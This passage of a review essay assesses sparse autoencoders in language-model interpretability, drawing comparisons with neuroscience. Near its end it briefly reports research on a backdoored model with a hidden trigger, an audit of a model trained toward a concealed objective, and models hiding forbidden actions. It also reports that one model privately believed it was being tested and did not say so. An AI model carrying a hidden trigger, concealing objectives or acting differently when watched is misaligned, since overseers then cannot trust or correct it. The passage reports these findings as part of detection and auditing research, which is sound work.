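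| Latents (n) | Average squared error with one active latent | Largest L1 penalty with two active latents and no error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 2.00 |
| 7 | 6.4% | 1.11 |
| 12 | 2.3% | 1.04 |
| 30 | 0.4% | 1.01 |

If an SAE represents each point on a circle with one active latent, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n², where n is the total number of latents, so more latents always help. If two latents can be active at once, a total of three is enough for perfect reconstruction, but dividing the circle more finely still lowers the L1 penalty. An SAE can therefore keep splitting a circle even though the circle has no natural pieces.

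Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In compact capture, the same small group of latents reconstructs the whole shape. In shattering, nearly separate sets of latents reconstruct different parts of it. In dilution, many overlapping latents contribute to the reconstruction, and no small group reconstructs the whole shape.

They proved that compact capture is possible if the dictionary contains suitable directions that overlap little, reconstruction is accurate and the search for the sparse code is ideal. They then mixed 48 artificial shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs with 512 latents came closest to compact capture with four active latents (k = 4), and did worse with fewer or more.

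On Llama 3.1 8B, five types of SAE mostly showed dilution. For each manifold, Bhalla and colleagues added the most useful latents one at a time, and reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. For the manifold of calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. The label "years ending in 7" could be accurate for one of these latents and still miss the larger structure.

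Tiling could also use up latents that an SAE needs for other features. In 2025, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath modelled how an SAE divides its latents between features, including manifolds. Suppose the error on a feature falls as n^(−β) when n latents represent it, and the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1 + α)). If β is greater than α, the number of features covered grows in proportion to the total number of latents, N. If β is smaller than α, common manifolds take up so many latents that this number grows only as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)).

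For a circle with one active latent, β is 2, so the problem arises only if feature frequency falls very quickly from common features to rare ones. Surfaces with more dimensions need many more tiles. For a four-dimensional surface, β is 0.5, and if α is 1, a million latents would cover only about 32,000 features, ignoring constants. Michaud and colleagues used their model to identify this risk, but their discussion of whether real SAEs are in this regime was only preliminary.

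### Reading a curve from a group of latents

Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry of the activations, so a researcher can still recover a tiled curve by examining the right latents together. The head-direction recordings support this, since many cells that each respond to a limited range of directions together reveal a ring. But the experimenters already knew which cells to include, whereas someone studying an SAE has to find a few related latents among tens of thousands.

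Similarity of direction doesn't reliably show which latents belong to the same feature, because latents for opposite points on a circle have opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used an Ising model, a method from physics that treats each latent as on or off. It estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active and for the other latents. Either tendency, if strong, can indicate that two latents share a manifold. For example, latents for Monday and Thursday may hardly ever be active together, even though both represent days of the week.

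In a test with three known manifolds and three latents from each, the Ising model and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the groups most clearly, while similarity between decoder directions did not separate them. Applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, whose activity tracked uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text.

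Grouping may also explain some of the differences between SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder directions from different SAEs matched poorly, but the SAEs' codes for points on the same manifold were strongly aligned. Two SAEs can divide a circle at different places and still both capture its shape. This does not explain every mismatch, because an SAE can also miss a feature completely.

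The defence works best for manifolds that researchers already know about. Latents that respond to several unrelated things interfere with the grouping, and Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping as a workaround until better methods treat whole manifolds as the basic units. Existing alternatives also have drawbacks. SpaDE, the encoder that Hindupur and colleagues designed for arrangements that other SAEs miss, explained about 62% of the variance in this comparison, while the standard types of SAE all explained at least 84%.

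### Structure in the reconstruction error

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct is structured rather than random. In 2024, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of this error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages.

If an SAE has no latent for a feature's direction, the activation's component along that direction stays in the error, so a missing feature would naturally produce error that a linear function of the activation can predict. Engels and colleagues found fewer signs of missing features in the part of the error that could not be predicted this way, and SAEs trained on that part performed worse. Searching for a better code with the same dictionary reduced the unpredictable part only slightly, so poor inference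 by one-pass encoders does not explain most of it.

Tiling may also cause unpredictable error, although this is an inference from the circle example. With seven latents and one active at a time, the error changes direction abruptly at each boundary between tiles. A linear function of the activation would predict only about 6% of the squared error. A larger dictionary would reduce this error without finding a missing feature. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the error along a known circle rises and falls between the latents' preferred points.

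The error also affects the language model's output more than its size suggests. In 2024, Gurnee replaced activations with SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same size. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token predictions about two to four and a half times as much. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance and still leave out information that later layers use.

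### What SAEs assume about time

An SAE also treats each token's activation separately. Its training objective adds up the error and the sparsity penalty over tokens, so shuffling all the activations from a book would leave the total unchanged. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that the features on one token are independent of those on every other token. The objective also assumes that the number of active features follows the same distribution throughout a text.

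Context in language can persist for many sentences, as when a story keeps its characters and setting. Lubana and colleagues found that activations from two language models varied along more dimensions later in a text, and that activations at the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. Some of this would occur by chance, since 500 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, like that of Gemma-2-2B, would account for about 22%, but the dependence on context is still substantial.

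Under the independence assumption, training does not reward an SAE for giving neighbouring tokens similar codes, though it can still do so. If an activation needs more latents than the SAE is allowed to use, nearby points on a manifold can have different sets of active latents, even when reconstruction is good. Lubana and colleagues proved this for SAEs whose limit on active latents is no higher than the number of directions in which the data can vary locally.

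Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into two parts:

xₜ = D zₚ,ₜ + D zₙ,ₜ

The predictable code zₚ comes from an attention layer, which combines information from earlier tokens, weighted by its relevance to the current one. The novel code zₙ is a sparse description of what remains after the predictable part is removed. The method resembles older neuroscience methods that separate slowly changing signals from fast ones.

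On Gemma-2-2B, the new method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs. Its predictable code was much more similar than SAE codes to the slowly changing part of the activations, scoring 0.75 against 0.35 to 0.37. In 50 stories written by GPT-5, tokens from the same event had similar predictable codes, while SAE codes mostly reflected local changes. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb, the predictable code linked the words in a way that fitted the correct reading, but the SAE codes fitted the misleading one better.

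Some of this advantage is built into the method. A code that combines information from earlier tokens will tend to change slowly, whether or not the language model represents events in the same way. Lubana and colleagues also tried changing the model's predictions through the predictable code. The model had learned from a long random sequence how nine words were linked. Replacing the current word's representation in the predictable code changed the predictions as expected for four of the nine words, and no other code worked for any of them.

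The method also has practical drawbacks. Nothing limits how many units are active in the predictable code, so a person cannot read it as a short list of features. In a deeper layer of Llama, the novel code eventually accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest this may reflect a real difference between layers. They present the method as a first example and expect better versions to follow. A useful control would be to average an ordinary SAE's latents over the preceding tokens and check how many of the same events appear.

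## Whether the system uses the features found

The fifth premise behind SAEs is that the language model uses the features they find. A latent can be stable and accurately labelled even if the model does not use the direction it represents. Testing the premise requires changing a system's activity and observing the effects. Neuroscientists have done this in mice by activating a few chosen cells with light. Intervening on a language model is far easier, but several of the best-known tests of SAEs measure how useful the latents are to people rather than whether the model uses them.

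### Decoding and use

A decoder, or probe, is a classifier trained to predict a property from recorded activity. If it works on new data, the activity contains information about the property. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, *a* for whether a text is French and *b* for whether it is a legal document, and the next layer computes 2*b*. A probe can use *a* to predict perfectly whether the text is French, but changing *a* does not change that layer's output.

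Recordings from animals also leave open whether the brain uses the features found in them. Tang and colleagues' decoder identified images by comparing a monkey's V1 activity with a stored average for each image. Nobody knows whether any later brain area makes a similar comparison. The eye's light-sensitive cells contain at least as much information about the image, since V1 receives its visual input through them, but nobody would conclude that those cells recognise what is in it.

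One way to go further is to remove the information and see whether behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues describe a method called amnesic probing, which takes the direction w that a probe has learned and subtracts the activation's component along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In the example, removing the direction for French does not change the next layer's output, 2b. The result is harder to interpret if the probe has learned a slightly wrong direction. If most of the French texts in its training data were also legal texts, it might learn (0.71, 0.71). Removing that direction from the activation of an English legal text, (0, 1), gives (−0.5, 0.5), so the next layer's output falls from 2 to 1. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the layer uses the language of the text. Removing a direction can also make it look as if a model does not use information that it does use, because a second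 copy elsewhere in the model may keep the output the same.

In another method, activation patching, researchers copy the component along w from one input's activation into another's and check whether the output changes to match. Barez and colleagues recommend three tests for an SAE latent. Switching it off should remove the concept from the model's responses (necessity), activating it alone should produce the concept (sufficiency), and its effects should be limited to that concept (specificity).

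### Activating a few cells in visual cortex

In 2019, two groups tested sufficiency in mouse V1. Both trained mice to lick for water when they saw stripes of one orientation but not another. They then used two-photon holographic optogenetics, in which shaped laser light makes individually chosen cells fire while a microscope records their neighbours.

Carrillo-Reid and colleagues first looked for ensembles, groups of cells that tended to fire together when a mouse saw the stripes. Some cells could set off the rest of their ensemble. Activating just two of these cells from the relevant ensemble improved the mice's performance. Activating the two cells with no stripes on the screen could reactivate the ensemble and make the mouse lick as if it had seen the stripes. Activating cells that were not selective for the stripes made performance worse.

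Marshel and colleagues used a laser to activate cells chosen by their preferred orientation. When they lowered the contrast of the stripes until the mice found the task difficult, activating cells that preferred the displayed orientation improved the mice's performance. Eventually the mice responded correctly to the laser alone. About 20 cells were enough, and sometimes fewer. Once the number of activated cells passed a critical level, activity spread to many other cells with related preferences, in a pattern resembling the one real stripes produced.

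These experiments are much stronger evidence of use than decoding is. When the experimenters activated particular cells, the mice's choices shifted in the direction that those cells' preferences predicted. The experiments also show that activity in very few cells can affect behavior, which would be unlikely if the code depended on the average of a whole population.

These experiments do not show that two cells, or 20, are enough to represent the stripes. The stimulated cells recruited others, so the mice may have responded to a much larger pattern. The experiments also tested sufficiency more directly than necessity, since neither group silenced only the ensemble. Experimenters could also tell from a lick which choice a mouse made, but not what it saw.

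Training is a further complication, because a mouse can learn to use activity that had no particular meaning before, as flies did with arbitrary patterns in the mushroom body. In 2020, Dalgleish and colleagues trained mice to report direct activation of cells in the part of cortex that serves the whiskers. The mice could detect about 14 active cells, and their performance stopped improving at about 37, although the experimenters had not selected cells for a shared response to touch. Training is less of a problem for the V1 experiments, because those mice had learned the task from real stripes, but it may have strengthened the links within an ensemble.

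Sparse coding predicts more specifically that units with overlapping elements should inhibit each other. Chettih and Harvey tested this in 2019 by activating one V1 cell at a time. On average, the cell suppressed its neighbours, and more strongly if they had similar preferences, as explaining away requires. Marshel and colleagues saw related cells excite each other instead, but only when they activated a larger group together. V1 cells may therefore compete when one fires and complete a familiar pattern when many do. Standard sparse coding models include this competition but don't complete patterns.

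### Latents as detectors

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on SAE latents than on raw activations. They collected 113 classification tasks and compared classifiers built on selected latents with five standard methods, such as logistic regression. They expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, and tested four: few training examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels in the training data, and test texts that differed systematically from the training texts.

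With so many tasks, SAE classifiers were bound to perform best on some of them. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used held-out examples to choose the best method for each task, and measured whether including SAEs among the options improved results. It gave no consistent gain in any of the four conditions. Latents helped expose misleading cues and poor labels in some datasets, but simple methods without an SAE could find the same problems.

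In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for a task that matters in practice, detecting users' harmful intentions. The team hoped that a classifier built on a few meaningful latents would not depend on accidental features of its training data and so would perform better on unfamiliar prompts.

| Classifier | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
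| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit even the training data | Poor |
| About 20 SAE latents | Good | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore discarded some relevant information that no better choice of latents could have recovered. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half the gap. The team concluded that it should give basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

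These are fair tests of whether someone who already knows what to look for should use an SAE, but weaker tests of the fifth premise. A linear probe can succeed with a direction that the model does not use, and a latent that the model does use may match human-defined categories poorly. That may not matter for detection, because a safety filter can be valuable without explaining how the model works. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to behave dangerously when its input contained a hidden trigger. A simple linear detector separated triggered from normal inputs with a score above 0.99 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), although the detector's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the dangerous behaviour.

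### Latents as controls

Steering, or changing an activation while the model is writing, is closer to a test of use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* showed that steering can work in striking cases, but did not compare it with simpler methods. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, includes that comparison. It covers 500 concepts and two sizes of the open model Gemma 2. For each concept, the researchers tried to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept, one for following the instruction and one for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

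Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while SAE latents scored about 0.17. A direction computed as the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it scored about 0.24. ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples, scored about 0.54. The difference in averages was also among the best detectors of a concept, scoring about 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with about 0.70 for the latents.

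Part of the problem was the choice of latent. AxBench took its concepts from the latents' automatically written labels, which usually describe the text that activates a latent. When the researchers instead used labelled examples to choose a latent for each concept, the detection score rose to about 0.92. Arad and colleagues (2025) found that latents that respond clearly to a concept in the input rarely produce it in the output. After they discarded latents with little coherent effect on the output, steering scores rose two- to threefold and matched those of supervised methods.

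Arad and colleagues' result restores the case for SAEs as a steering tool more than the case for the usual way of interpreting them. It implies that a label based on what activates a latent is a poor guide to what the latent does. The same distinction applies to a V1 cell, whose receptive field describes what drives the cell but not what its output contributes to later areas.

Successful steering would not fully establish the fifth premise either. Pushing an activation well outside its normal range may cause effects that never occur in ordinary use, just as a laser can make cells fire together in ways a natural scene would not. An SAE can also steer a model without an accurate dictionary, as Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs did.

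### Finding what nobody was looking for

Probing and steering benchmarks start from a list of known concepts, but SAEs have a better record when the researcher has no such list. Movva, Peng and colleagues' HypotheSAEs (2025) trains an SAE on vectors for whole texts and selects latents that predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. A language model then describes those latents. On real datasets, HypotheSAEs produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the methods it was compared with. The latents do not have to be features that any model uses, because the aim is to learn about the texts.

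Comparing two versions of a model is a similar task. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that began to behave badly in general after training on bad advice in one narrow area. They looked for latents that had become more active after that training and found one associated with morally dubious characters. Increasing its activation made the original model misbehave, and reducing it made the altered model behave better. They found the latent without knowing what to look for and then confirmed its effects, which is the kind of evidence the fifth premise needs.

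Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that an L1 penalty can distort such comparisons by making a latent appear unique to the retrained model when the original also represents it. This error was less common with a BatchTopK dictionary.

To test the whole process of investigation, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model ordinary messages, did not. In a later comparison of eight techniques, examining the training data and examining SAE latents were the most effective, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, March '25*. But the people making that comparison already knew the objective, and the artificial documents used in training made the cause easier to find than it would be in a real case.

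### Circuits made of the model's own neurons

To explain how a model produces an answer, a researcher needs to find the parts that produce it and the connections between them, together called a circuit. Researchers who use SAE latents as the parts usually do so because a model's own neurons seemed too numerous and too mixed to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the model has to choose between "does" and "do".

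They estimated how much each neuron or latent contributed to the choice, kept the most important ones and fixed all the others at their average values. They scored a circuit C by its faithfulness:

(preference with C alone − preference with nothing intact) / (preference of the full model − preference with nothing intact)

"Preference" here is how strongly the model favours the correct verb form. If the preference is 4 for the full model, 0 when every part is fixed at its average, and 3.6 when only the circuit works normally, faithfulness is 0.9. A second test disabled the circuit instead, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete.

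Circuits of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests, and circuits of SAE latents had to be about as large. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs because they used a less accurate method of estimating contributions and measured the MLP's output, where the neurons' values have already been mixed together. Circuits built from those outputs had to be about 100 times larger. The neurons' own values are a more natural choice because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

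Arora and colleagues then traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 important neurons, they picked 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into groups for ideas such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. Altering the group for the idea of a state did not change the top answer, so that group's label is less certain. Selecting the 23 neurons by hand also makes the circuit look neater than it is.

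*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by the company Goodfire, makes a larger claim. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single main role, though some had several. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from a written description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, which is good evidence for the descriptions because the result depends on the neuron's effect as well as on the text that activates it. The 95% accuracy in predicting whether a neuron fires is less impressive because the comparison was with random text.

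Cammarata's companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. In InceptionV1, an early image model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data, 99–100% were. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a result from an image model cannot settle what happens in the residual stream of a language model.

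The neuron results change the comparison with the brain. If the residual stream resembles the optic nerve, the MLP, rather than an SAE, may correspond to V1. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP expands 4,096 dimensions into 14,336 neurons, and unlike an SAE's latents, these neurons send their output to the rest of the model. This comparison is an inference from the architecture. Superposition could still be true, because a neuron with one role in a grammar task may have other roles elsewhere, and a short list of neurons for one behaviour is weak evidence of how many properties the model stores.

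Even with an ideal dictionary, researchers would still have to work out how the features connect. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that features that share a small number of dimensions can appear strongly connected even when they never act together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these apparent connections went unused over millions of tokens. A stricter test is to run the model using the dictionary's output in place of its own. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with a learned dictionary's version of its output, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts.

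### Predicting responses in the human brain

Neuroscientists also use SAE latents. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used brain scans of eight people who each listened to 200 sentences three times. They gave the same sentences to Gemma-2-2B and averaged each latent over the words of a sentence. They then searched for a small set of latents that predicted the response at each point in the left side of the brain. They also included surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words were to the model.

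A Matryoshka SAE predicted the responses about as well as the model's full activations did, using an average of 18 latents per point in the first set of areas tested. Surprisal alone was enough to predict the points that responded to difficult sentences, but predicting those that responded to abstract or concrete meanings also required the latents. For example, a latent for scenes and locations had a negative weight at 156 of the 160 points that preferred abstract sentences.

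With this method, latents for people, relationships and pronouns were the best predictors at one group of points that earlier analyses had left unexplained. Lepori and colleagues searched for the same pattern elsewhere and found it clearly in five of the eight participants. In those five, 80% of the matching points lay in a region associated with thinking about other minds, compared with 23% of points that the same latents predicted in a different way. The search didn't use information about location, so the method itself is unlikely to have caused the clustering.

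Across the brain's language areas, the most useful latents came mainly from the SAE's first 128, which capture the most general information, out of roughly 32,000. Lepori and colleagues see this as a correspondence between the brain and the model. It may also reflect the data, since 200 sentences offer few chances to detect a rare topic's effect, though the researchers checked that enough of the finer latents were active. Some of the most frequently chosen latents tracked the number of tokens in a sentence, which depends partly on how the model divides up words.

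None of this shows that the brain uses these features. The method predicts brain activity from latents, so it has the same limits as decoding, because two systems that respond to the same sentences will share much of their structure. Each point in a scan also pools the activity of many thousands of neurons, so the small number of latents per point doesn't show whether individual neurons fire sparsely.

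### Where practice stands

The two largest industrial groups that built SAEs have moved away from the goal SAEs were meant to serve. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team's main long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

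Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the state of AI than with sparse coding. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. The difficulty of giving a complete account also played a part, and translating activations into ordinary language has proved easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such methods but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

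One of these methods replaces the sparse code with a paragraph of text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers had to confirm these findings with other methods because the training objective is still reconstruction, as it is for an SAE. Barez and colleagues add that existing systems of this general kind often work out the original text and infer a plausible explanation from that.

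Researchers still use sparse dictionaries, but make more modest claims about them. In a November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat an SAE's features as one approximate decomposition among several, and to test by intervention whether the model uses them. They suggest that probes and other supervised methods may be more reliable for concepts that someone can already name.
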